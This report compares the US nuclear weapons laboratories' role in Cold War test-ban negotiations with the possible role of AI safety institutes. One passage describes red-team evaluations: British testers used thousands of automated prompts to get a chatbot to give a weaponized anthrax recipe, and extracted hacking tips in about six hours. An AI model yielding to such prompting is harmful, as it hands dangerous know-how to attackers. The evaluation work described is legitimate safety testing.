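# Could AI safety institutes do for AI agreements what national weapons laboratories did for nuclear arms control?

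## What did weapons laboratories do in arms control, and what are AI safety institutes?

A weapons laboratory is a state-owned laboratory that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. The United States has two that design the explosives, Los Alamos and Livermore, and a third, Sandia, that engineers the other parts of a bomb or warhead. During the Cold War their scientists also took part in arms control, the effort of rival states to limit their weapons by agreement. A government considering a limit on nuclear tests asked the people who built its weapons what it would give up under the limit, what the other side could gain by cheating and how the cheating could be detected.

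An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. If governments ever agree to limit what AI developers may build or release, they will face much the same questions as they did in nuclear arms control. The weapons laboratories became a technical authority in that field, meaning a body whose judgement on technical facts a government relies on when it decides whether to accept a limit. AI safety institutes might come to play the same role, since they already employ people who examine frontier models for the state.

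### The laboratories and how the state owns them

The US government set up Los Alamos, in New Mexico, in 1943 to build the first atomic bomb. A second laboratory, Livermore, opened in California in 1952. The Soviet Union had exploded its own atomic bomb in 1949, about a decade sooner than most American experts thought possible, and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller had responded by pressing for a faster hydrogen bomb programme. According to University of California (2018), the government also wanted a second laboratory to provide competition and peer review in weapons design. The two laboratories did compete, and Bartman (2023), in *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*, repeats a joke that a Livermore weapons scientist told in the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

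The government owns each site and sets its mission, while an outside organisation hires the scientists and runs the laboratory under contract. For more than fifty years that organisation was the University of California, which at first took no fee while the government carried the financial risk. In the 2000s the government opened both contracts to competition, and since then companies in which the university is a partner have run the two laboratories. According to the university, the Livermore contract now runs to September 2031.

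The laboratories are legally federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which exist to meet special, long-term needs that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet. An FFRDC must be objective and independent, stay free of conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to the agency that funds it. The University of California says this arrangement is why officials can trust the laboratories' advice, but the university is the contractor and is describing its own service. The arrangement also does more to neutralise the contractor's interests than those of a laboratory that designs bombs, which has a stake in whether it may keep testing them.

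### What a nuclear test is for, and the bans

For most of the Cold War, the surest way to learn whether a new weapon worked was to explode one. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled. By 1960 the Navy was putting a Livermore warhead on its Polaris submarine missiles, a device that had to be less than a tenth the size of any earlier weapon of its kind. Tests also produced measurements that the laboratories used to check their calculations, and the two sometimes disagreed. In the 1960s, Bartman writes, the data seemed to show that some of the expected energy was missing, and physicists solved the puzzle only with experiments that began in the early 2000s.

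A limit on testing therefore makes new designs harder to develop and, over the years, makes it harder to be sure that the old ones still work. Governments have agreed on such limits four times:

- 1958–61: The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban on all tests. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and that ended the negotiations for the time being, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) recounts in its anniversary history.
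- 1963: American, Soviet and British ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It forbids tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and leaves underground tests alone. It took effect on 10 October, according to Grant (2020), in *Cold War watchmen*.
- 1974: The Threshold Test Ban Treaty set a ceiling of 150 kilotons for underground tests, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Questions about how to verify the ceiling remained open until the 1980s.
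- 1996: The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear test. President Clinton signed it, the Senate has not ratified it, and it is not in force. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992 under a moratorium of its own, and had not tested again when Bartman wrote in April 2023.

### Five tasks

The laboratories' work on these agreements falls into five tasks. The list is this report's own standard for comparison, based on the American record, and does not come from any treaty or statute.

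1. Know the technology from inside. The team behind the Polaris warhead knew from its own work which designs were within reach and which still needed a test.
2. Advise on the cost of a limit. The cost includes the designs a state gives up and whatever a cheat could gain. During the test-ban debate of 1957–63, Livermore scientists warned that a large underground cavity could weaken the shock from an explosion by a factor of 30 to 50, so that a sizeable test might pass for a small one on distant seismometers. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory history calls this a key issue in the American negotiating position.
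3. Develop means of checking it. In 1959 Los Alamos and Sandia formed a committee to find out whether satellites could detect nuclear explosions at high altitude or in space. Los Alamos physicists then designed sensors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that such a blast gives off, and Sandia built the systems that recorded and transmitted the data. The result was Project Vela, six pairs of satellites that the United States launched between 1963 and 1970.
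4. Staff negotiations. Eileen Vergino, a Livermore geophysicist, gave technical support to the American delegates in Geneva during the long talks on the 1974 treaty. This was routine. In *Laboratory and arms control*, an undated article in which four senior Livermore staff discuss the laboratory's role, the abstract notes that delegations often included members or advisers from Livermore, whose arguments drew on their expertise in weapons design.
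5. Assure the state afterwards that it is still secure. Since testing stopped, Los Alamos and Livermore have assessed their weapons every year by simulation and by experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and each reviews the other's work. The programme goes by the name of stockpile stewardship.

Vela is the strongest example of the laboratories' value to arms control, but its role is easy to overstate. Grant, writing for Los Alamos's own magazine, claims that the 1963 treaty would not have happened without it. A retired Los Alamos physicist told her that Kennedy had trouble winning agreement to a treaty until he had assurances that someone could monitor it. But the first pair of satellites was launched on 17 October 1963, a week after the treaty took effect, to find out whether a detection system was feasible at all. When the Senate considered the treaty that autumn, it had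 a well-founded promise from people it believed. That trust is strong evidence of the laboratories' standing, perhaps stronger than a working satellite would have been.

The laboratories did not do this alone. The Defense Department's research agency paid for the sensors, a private company built the satellites, and the Air Force processed the data. Likewise, an AI safety institute should not have to do every job itself.

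### The institutes

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later told the New York Times that they had said the pace of development surprised even them (published in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). He announced the institute that November at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025.

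The Biden administration announced an American counterpart at the time of the summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It has changed its name twice since and is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that sets out its duties. The name uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses the models of foreign rivals.

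Other governments followed, and The Star lists similar bodies in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. In 2024 a group of governments joined their institutes in an international network, which first met in San Francisco that November. China was not a founding member, which matters if arms control is the model, because the parties to arms control agreements are usually rivals. The British and American bodies have also run a joint pre-deployment evaluation.

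### How an evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by outsiders before its developer releases it. The company voluntarily signs an agreement with the institute and gives its testers access when a new model is close to release. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the US centre works this way with five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

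Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's May 2026 statement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Safeguards are measures that make a released model refuse or block dangerous requests. Developers reduce or remove them for testing because, when a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, the tester can't tell whether it could.

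The testers then set the model tasks and score the results. One of the British institute's tests requires the model to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Testers can track progress by comparing scores across successive models. The success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In the United States, experts from other agencies can take part in the testing, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

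With the safeguards in place, testers instead want to know how long the refusals hold. The Star describes a session in which four British experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of weaponized anthrax. It declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to extract hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

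The institute gives its results to the company, which tries to fix the weaknesses and tells the institute what it has done. Some findings become public, occasionally quickly. In April 2026, for example, the British institute published its results on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Much of the research is shared only with certain agencies and companies. The US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that had not yet been released. The company still decides whether to release a model, because the British institute has no regulatory power and the American agreements are voluntary.

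Institutes can test open-weight models without the developer's consent, because the trained parameters are published and anyone can run them. The US centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing an agreement of this kind. However, an institute that relies on published parameters can't test a model before it is available to everyone.

### Makers and testers

The weapons laboratories advised on weapons they had made. A Livermore adviser in Geneva who had to explain what a 150-kiloton limit would rule out could ask colleagues who had designed such devices, and his government owned the designs, the test site and the data. Companies, not the AI safety institutes, make frontier models, and the institutes test what the companies agree to show them.

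Sources disagree about how much an institute learns of the equivalent. The Star reports that the British researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, while the AI Security Institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the access consists of conversations that leave out the training details, but in either case the institute depends on the companies' permission. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged this in October 2026, when he confirmed that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

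AI safety institutes have one advantage over the weapons laboratories because they don't build the technology they assess. Every test ban threatened part of the laboratories' own work, so they had a stake in the bans they advised on. An institute that recommended a limit on frontier models would lose no product, though it would still need the companies' goodwill to get access to their next model.

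## Where did the laboratories' authority on test limits come from?

Presidents and senators consulted Los Alamos and Livermore about test bans, even though the laboratories had a stake in the answer, because on many questions they had nobody better to ask. Several things kept them dependent on the laboratories between 1957 and 1963, during the American debate that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

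The most obvious source was experience. The laboratories' designers had built and fired nuclear devices, and had seen some of them fizzle. When Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to police a test ban, the American advisers included Harold Brown, an associate director of Livermore, and J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) names Brown as one of two Americans who did the basic work on the monitoring system that the meeting recommended. Bomb designers were well suited to that job because they knew what an explosion gives off and could guess how someone might try to hide one.

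The laboratories and their parent agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, also held the test records. To learn how an underground explosion's signal appears from far away, a seismologist needs to know the explosion's time, depth and yield, and only the people who fired it could supply all three. The laboratories had a monopoly on knowledge of the bombs, but others could record the seismic waves. The Defense Department had its own seismologists and employed several of the people who ran the American network for detecting foreign tests.

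Secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check what insiders said. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published the answers of 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists to a questionnaire on detecting underground explosions. Some thought detection was possible, some thought it was possible only for certain explosions, and others thought too little was known to say. A government panel with access to classified data had studied the question that spring, but its report was still secret eight years later, when Jacobson and Stein published their book.

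Secrecy sometimes helped supporters of a ban. In February 1962 the commission announced a Soviet underground test and would say only that the yield was "well above the threshold of detectability". Many people took this as good news for monitoring. The government later disclosed that the explosion was 40 to 50 kilotons, near a known proving ground in a region with few earthquakes. Nobody would have doubted that the West could detect such a test.

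Having two laboratories meant the government could get a second opinion from people able to understand the first. Los Alamos was generally more sympathetic to a test ban than Livermore throughout the negotiations, but there is little more in the published history about their rivalry on this subject. The laboratories reviewed each other's designs, but the scientists who checked particular claims about a ban in these years usually came from outside both.

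Finally, the laboratories had ready access to senior officials. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, presented their views in meetings with the president. When Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, proposed eight or twelve inspection stations in the Soviet Union, Strauss replied that Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence thought several score were necessary. Congress could call the laboratory directors to testify. Two successive Pentagon research chiefs also came from Livermore. Herbert York, the laboratory's first director, served under Eisenhower, and Brown, who ran the laboratory in 1960–61, succeeded him.

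### Clean bombs and a second set of advisers

In June 1957 Lawrence and Teller used that access to urge "clean bombs" on Eisenhower. Most of a hydrogen bomb's radioactive fallout comes from splitting uranium or plutonium, so a design that gets more of its energy from fusion produces less fallout. Advocates claimed that recent tests had already cut the worldwide fallout from large explosions by up to 96 per cent.

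The argument was clever because fallout was the public's main complaint against testing. If a few more years of tests would yield weapons that spared bystanders, a ban would leave the world with the dirty ones. Eisenhower had no independent way to judge how clean a bomb could become or how many tests it would take. Khrushchev dismissed the whole idea. According to the notes of a White House *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) that July, he had called it stupid to discuss clean atomic weapons, since nothing that did such a dirty job could be clean.

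Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concludes from government archives and private papers that the president strongly wanted an agreement to stop testing. If so, the advice he received held him back. Greene (2015), in *Captive of a Scientific‐Technological Elite*, argues that a small group inside the administration "monopolized the technical conclusions" on which policy depended. "Monopolized" seems a fair description of the situation in the summer of 1957.

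It fits the following year less well. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower brought a group of scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee, led by his new special assistant for science, James Killian. One member was the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led Los Alamos's theoretical division during the war. He could read the classified data and argue with Teller as an equal.

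Bethe headed the secret panel that studied a test ban in early 1958. Its members came from the intelligence and defence agencies and the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a collection of declassified papers, Killian wrote on 28 March that the panel had considered only whether monitoring was feasible and what each side would lose technically if tests stopped. Its main findings, which Jacobson and Stein infer from other evidence, were that the existing American network could fairly easily detect large explosions at ground level or in the atmosphere, but that detecting small ones, and being sure what they were, would require an international network of stations, as well as aircraft to collect radioactive debris.

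In April the advisory committee went beyond the question of feasibility and advised that a ban soon after that year's test series would work to America's technical advantage. Bethe reasoned that the United States was ahead and that further testing on both sides could only shrink its lead. Teller drew the opposite conclusion from much the same knowledge. For the first time the president had two technically competent answers to choose between.

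### Geneva, summer 1958

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a test ban. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) recounts that Khrushchev had called such talks a delaying tactic but accepted them in May 1958, which led to the Conference of Experts. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters in June that the conference's members would treat detection as "a purely scientific technical matter" and that he foresaw no need for political guidance.

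The administration did not choose its delegates as if it believed this. Strauss proposed Teller, then Lawrence when Teller met strong resistance. Both opposed a ban. Killian recommended the other two delegates: Robert Bacher of the California Institute of Technology, who was mildly in favour, and James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who was seen as neutral and became chairman. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles met all three before they left and stressed how much he and the president valued their task. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference, which upset the balance of views, though the Livermore advisers kept in touch with Teller in California by cable and telephone.

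The conference ran from 1 July to 21 August, with Britain, France and Canada on the American side and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania on the Soviet one. Scoville, who attended as an American adviser, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that it was in effect a meeting of two parties. Semen Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat on the Soviet panel, never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was settling his side's position. The Americans had brought three diplomats of modest rank as advisers. Governments had used scientists as advisers at many earlier talks, but Jacobson and Stein know of no earlier case in which governments gave a group of scientists its own negotiating task.

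Underground explosions gave them the most trouble. A distant station can pick up the tremor, but analysts then have to distinguish it from an earthquake. The best clue in 1958 was the direction of the ground's first movement. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every station should record a first push away from the source, whereas an earthquake pushes towards some stations and away from others. The clue works only if the first movement stands out from the background noise, and in a small, distant event it often doesn't.

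The experts had data from only one deep underground explosion, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. Several stations within about 650 miles recorded it, as did two farther away, the most distant in Fairbanks, Alaska, about 2,350 miles from the test. Observers in Fairbanks probably would not have noticed the signal if the government had not announced the test in advance. On-site inspection looked no easier, since investigators who knew the explosion's exact location still needed more than two months to find radioactive material from it.

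The conference used this to produce a plan for the whole world. Its report recommended a network of 170 to 180 control posts, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report*, and declared a "workable and effective" system technically feasible. But the experts estimated, in a passage that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes, that between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would give signals indistinguishable from those of a five-kiloton underground explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the suspicious ones. The diplomats had this report when they opened test-ban negotiations on 31 October.

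### What the next tests did to the agreement

The United States finished another test series in the same month. It included seven underground explosions, five of which sent out useful seismic waves, and in January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviet side that small explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. The Soviet Union refused for months to consider the new data. When its scientists finally came back to Geneva that November, the two sides fitted different lines to the same explosions:

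- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

M is the magnitude of the seismic signal, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet line 4.2. The lines converge as yields rise and cross at about 45 kilotons. The dispute was therefore about small explosions, the kind a country would choose if it wanted to cheat.

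The gap of half a magnitude mattered because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. In 1958 the experts had estimated that about 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. Any of these could be mistaken for a secret test, or used to explain one away. The Americans now raised the estimate to 25,000, while the Soviet scientists lowered it to 7,400 and, in their final report, to 3,000.

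Much of the dispute concerned which measurements to exclude. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out readings from two Californian stations and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, where he considered magnitudes unreliable. The Americans kept them in, and the statistician John Tukey told Riznichenko that other statisticians would find his procedure very peculiar. The two delegations also argued about the quality of the American seismograph. Barth, who read the verbatim records, found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. But the data were consistent with both interpretations, and Barth found no sign that the American scientists had orders to disagree or that the Soviet scientists did not believe what they said.

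The authority that came from running the tests did not extend beyond the United States. The new data were decisive in Washington, where the conclusions of 1958 lost much of their weight within months, but the Soviet delegation treated the same data as the opinion of an interested party. Carl Romney, the American who argued most of the case on magnitudes, worked for the Defense Department rather than a weapons laboratory, but that made no difference to the Soviet delegation.

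### The big hole

Worse followed for supporters of a ban. At Teller's suggestion, physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, had worked out in 1958 how to hide an underground test. An ordinary underground bomb sits tightly packed in rock, and much of its energy goes into melting and deforming the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back, and the signal is much weaker. RAND's Albert Latter and his colleagues calculated that a cavity could reduce it by a factor of as much as 300. On that figure a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, might look like one kiloton. (The factor of 30 to 50 in Livermore's own history is more modest.)

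The Soviet scientists attacked the theory in Geneva in 1959. One argued that a cavity would have essentially no effect, another that it might even strengthen the signal. Their chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, pointed out that Latter and Teller had written a book against a test ban, and asked whether Latter had come to help achieve a ban or to prevent one. The suspicion was reasonable, but it had no bearing on whether the physics was right. Bethe, who wanted a ban, was on the same delegation and also defended the theory.

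In 1959 American scientists set off pairs of equal chemical charges in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana, one in a spherical cavity and the other packed tightly in the salt. The charges ranged from 20 pounds to a ton. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* reports that the experiment confirmed that a cavity weakens the seismic signal. Theory had predicted a reduction by a factor of 130.

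The figures of 130 and 300 differ because they compare an explosion in a salt cavity with different packed charges. The lower figure uses a packed charge in salt, and the higher one uses a packed charge in tuff, the compacted volcanic ash of the Nevada test site. American scientists expected a packed charge in salt to give a signal two and a half times weaker than one in tuff, and multiplying 130 by two and a half gives a little over 300. But when the United States fired a packed five-kiloton device in salt in New Mexico in December 1961, in a test called Gnome, the signal was several times stronger than that of an equal explosion in tuff. Stations as far away as Japan detected it.

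Gnome did not disprove muffling, because there was no large cavity, although many people concluded that it had. It did remove the reason for multiplying by two and a half. Another result was discouraging, though few outsiders heard about it. From the seismic signals alone, American scientists would have put the explosion 80 miles down, when its true depth was 1,200 feet, and dismissed it as an earthquake.

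A proper trial needed a nuclear explosion in a cavity, which took years to arrange. The testing moratorium ruled this out until September 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission had set up a programme in early 1960, but ran out of money for it in early 1962 and restarted it that autumn with Defense Department funds. Planners estimated that a cavity for even a 100-ton explosion would cost $3.2 million. The United States eventually created a cavity by firing a 5.3-kiloton nuclear device, Salmon, in a Mississippi salt dome, and then fired a much smaller one, Sterling, inside it. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates the two explosions to 22 October 1964 and 3 December 1966.

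Sterling had a yield of 0.38 kilotons. Calculations just before the test predicted a decoupling factor of about 125. The measured factor was about 72, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The principle was sound, but the original argument's figure of 300 was about four times too high.

Even the figure of 72 overstates how much a cheat could hide, because he has to dig the hole. To fully muffle a five-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 900 metres, he needs a spherical cavity about 73 metres across. The cavity's volume has to grow with the yield, so the 300-kiloton explosion of the 1959 argument would need one about 285 metres across at the same depth. The council's seismologists write that experts generally consider the technique impractical above ten kilotons, and they doubt that a country of concern to the United States could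 use it to hide even one kiloton. They had far better instruments than anyone had in 1959, but the engineering objection could already be made then. Brown at Livermore recognised that the real problem was whether anyone could make such a hole, and at what cost.

The episode shows how people who could think of a way to cheat came to set the terms of the debate. Supporters of a ban had to show that a monitoring system would catch every plausible evasion, while opponents needed only one that nobody could yet rule out. A few physicists produced the muffling theory within months, but nobody measured the effect in a nuclear test until three years after the treaty, and only a government with spare bombs could do so. The moratorium had added to the problem by forbidding the experiment that might have reduced the doubt. This gave weapons scientists a good deal of power without their having to be dishonest,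 since the theory was true.

### Detection, and where the treaty drew its line

While the talks were still going on, Eisenhower looked for a way around the problem of detecting underground tests. He asked Killian to consider whether the United States could accept a system that could detect atmospheric tests and underground tests above a certain size, with a ban limited to those tests, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. The scope of the ban would then depend on what scientists could detect.

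The other response was to improve detection. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, a senior department official told Eisenhower in 1960 that the government greatly wanted to press on with Project Vela and its research into detecting underground explosions. The official also feared that the Soviet Union would end the talks on the ground that Washington wasn't serious.

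Much of Vela's work was seismological, though people remember it for its satellites. Congress appropriated $51.4 million for the project in fiscal years 1960 and 1961. The Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, offered modern instruments to 125 stations worldwide in return for copies of their records. A new station at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, performed better than expected. By July 1961, American scientists thought it could locate explosions of about one kiloton from more than 2,000 miles away, but could begin to distinguish them from earthquakes only when they approached five kilotons. Barth reports that the Defense Department raised government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The money turned a small academic discipline into a large profession, which gave the government more experts outside the weapons laboratories to consult about underground tests.

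The laboratories continued to lead the work on detecting nuclear tests in space. In Geneva in 1959, American, British and Soviet scientists took less than three weeks to agree on how to detect explosions in space. Time magazine reported that they recommended five or six satellites weighing several thousand pounds each. The Vela satellites carried the laboratories' sensors and could watch for Soviet tests without requiring permission to enter Soviet territory. Underground monitoring did require that permission, and the American and Soviet governments never agreed on the number of inspections. The 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests and did not provide for inspectors.

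### The laboratories before the Senate

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the treaty from 12 to 27 August 1963. The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which was more hostile, had been taking evidence on test-ban proposals since May. Muffling mattered less now that underground tests would remain legal. Senators wanted to know what the country would give up by ending atmospheric tests, and the people who had run the laboratories disagreed about the answer.

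Teller opposed the treaty before both bodies. He said that the country needed knowledge of weapons effects that only atmospheric tests could supply, and he wanted more work on missile defence. John Foster, then director of Livermore, was more guarded and called the treaty "disadvantageous" from "purely technical-military considerations". Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, supported it, speaking for himself and most of his staff. He granted that there were risks but thought a vigorous programme of underground tests could keep them small. York also supported the treaty.

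So did Brown, who had directed Livermore until two years earlier and now testified for the Defense Department. He knew what Foster knew, and Jacobson and Stein suggest that his new job explains why the two men differed. Brown had to decide every day whether one military project was worth more than another, while many Livermore scientists were inclined to argue that cost did not matter where national defence was at stake. Jacobson and Stein admit this is a guess, but it would explain a good deal. A witness who knew weapons could tell what the treaty would prevent, but how he weighed that against a slower arms race depended partly on his office and his politics.

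Because the experts disagreed, senators could find a qualified witness to support either vote. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported ratification on condition that the government adopted safeguards, and Kennedy gave the Senate written assurances on 11 September. He promised to continue underground testing "vigorously and diligently", to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, to improve the means of detection and to "maintain strong weapons laboratories". The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Four of the 19 opponents sat on the seven-member Preparedness Subcommittee. The laboratories kept their funding and their test site, and continued to collect the data that had made officials listen to them.

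## Did the laboratories help or obstruct limits on testing?

The 1963 treaty still let the laboratories test underground, so any tighter limit would restrict that testing. Critics say the laboratories obstructed such limits, and that whenever a ban came close, weapons scientists gave a new technical reason to delay it: clean bombs, then explosions hidden in cavities, then the reliability of ageing warheads and, around 1990, the safety of warheads in accidents. Defenders answer that the laboratories gave presidents accurate but unwelcome advice, invented ways of checking limits, and after 1992 worked out how to maintain an arsenal without testing it. Neither account fits all four main episodes between 1977 and 1999.

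### Carter's shrinking ban

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 wanting to end all nuclear tests. Verification had become less of an obstacle. After years of refusing any monitoring on its territory, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to unmanned seismic stations there. It also agreed to suspend the nuclear explosions it used for civil engineering. American, Soviet and British negotiators began work in Geneva that October.

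The argument in Washington then moved to reliability, meaning confidence that a warhead will still explode with about the intended power after years in storage. Kincade noted this shift, and the vigorous lobbying that came with it, in *Banning nuclear tests* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Reliability suited the laboratories better than verification had, because by the 1970s plenty of seismologists outside Los Alamos and Livermore could check a claim about detection, but very few people elsewhere could say whether a particular warhead would still work. In July 1977, according to papers published by the Department of Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that if underground testing stopped, the laboratories' other work would become critical to the deterrent.

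On 20 May 1978 Carter decided to seek a five-year test ban. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the decision in its newsletter and disputed the laboratory leaders' conviction that the laboratories had to stay open indefinitely. That summer the two directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, told Carter in person that the country could not keep its stockpile reliable without tests.

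In August three men with comparable knowledge wrote to the president to contradict them. Norris Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, and Carson Mark had headed its theoretical division. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb the United States exploded. They argued that the country had almost always kept its weapons working by taking them apart and inspecting them, and had very rarely exploded one from storage to check that it worked. Later reviews support this claim. The American Physical Society notes that few underground explosions explicitly served to check the reliability of stockpiled weapons, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that most tests were for developing new designs.

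The United States scaled back its proposal anyway. Carter had first sought a ban with no time limit, but by September the proposed term had fallen from five years to three, and no treaty followed. Agnew later claimed that he and Batzel had changed Carter's mind, but Carter had given up on a permanent ban before their meeting, and others had been pressing him too. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* attributes the failure partly to strong opposition inside the administration, including from the Joint Chiefs. Kincade also cites doubts about whether the Senate would ratify a treaty. The directors probably helped to reduce the proposed term from five years to three. They had an advantage over Bradbury and Mark, who had retired, because they still ran the laboratories. A president who overruled them would have had to defend the decision to senators who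 could call them as witnesses.

### What counts as a defect?

In 1987, when Congress was again considering tighter limits, six members sought a second opinion from inside Livermore by asking Batzel to make Ray Kidder, one of his weapons physicists, available for a study. Kidder had already disputed a 1983 report in which J. W. Rosengren argued that a ban would badly damage the country's ability to maintain a reliable stockpile. Rosengren defended the report, and Kidder argued in his reply, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, that nobody had needed a nuclear test to find or correct the problems in three of the warheads at issue.

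The members asked whether past problems showed that the country needed nuclear tests to find or fix faults, and whether it could instead rely on inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture (building new copies of existing warheads). Batzel agreed to the study and gave Kidder access to the material. He also had George Miller, the associate director in charge of weapons work, write a separate report.

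Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, answered yes to the first question. They answered the second with a qualified yes for the short term and a definite no for the longer term. They defined the short term as the time it takes designers' judgement to decay without tests, perhaps only three to five years. On that estimate, the three-year ban that Carter's negotiators had ended up with would have done the stockpile little harm.

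Their main evidence was historical. A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and in three-quarters of those cases the tests had also revealed the problem. They listed 15 designs, nine from Los Alamos and six from Livermore, out of 41 in all. The cases vary a good deal:

| Warhead | Problem | How it came to light | What nuclear tests then did |
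|---|---|---|---|
| W45, for the Terrier missile and other weapons | Half the expected yield after ageing | A nuclear test after the 1958–61 moratorium | Five tests set new yield figures and maintenance rules |
| W47, for the Polaris missile | Corrosion in a safety mechanism made many warheads duds | Checks on sampled warheads | One test certified a replacement trigger |
| W68, for the Poseidon missile | The chemical explosive was decomposing | Routine inspection | A test of the rebuilt warhead gave a lower yield than expected |
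| W79, for an artillery shell | A complex part could not go into production in time | The designers knew before deployment | One test certified a later redesign |
| W80, for an air-launched cruise missile | The trigger almost failed in the cold | A nuclear test as deployment was about to begin | A second test confirmed the fix |
| W84, for a ground-launched cruise missile | Lower yield than expected | A nuclear test of a unit deployed for a year | A further test ruled out a marginal design |

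Miller and colleagues counted a design if a nuclear test had found a problem, measured it or certified the fix. An unfinished part in the W79 therefore counted the same as a missile force full of W47 duds. The count also included changes that made a working bomb safer, such as the B61's switch to a chemical explosive much less likely to go off in an accident. The authors say that nobody had ever judged the original B61 unreliable. Also included was the W80, which failed a test before it entered service. Tests revealed problems in only three of Livermore's own six designs, so the Los Alamos cases must account for most of the three-quarters.

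In *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, Kidder (1987) reviewed 14 weapon designs that opponents of a test ban often cited. He concluded that the experience with them had "little if any relevance" to keeping the existing stockpile reliable (abstract). He thought the warheads then in service were robust enough that remanufactured copies would deserve confidence without a proof test.

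The dates support his case. Seven new designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium, when nobody could test them, and Miller and colleagues themselves attribute some of the trouble to the moratorium. Half of the ten designs deployed between 1961 and 1964 developed problems that needed tests. A ban that froze a stockpile of tested designs would not repeat those conditions. The W80 is a good argument for testing a new warhead at low temperatures before deploying it, but few new warheads would be deployed under a ban.

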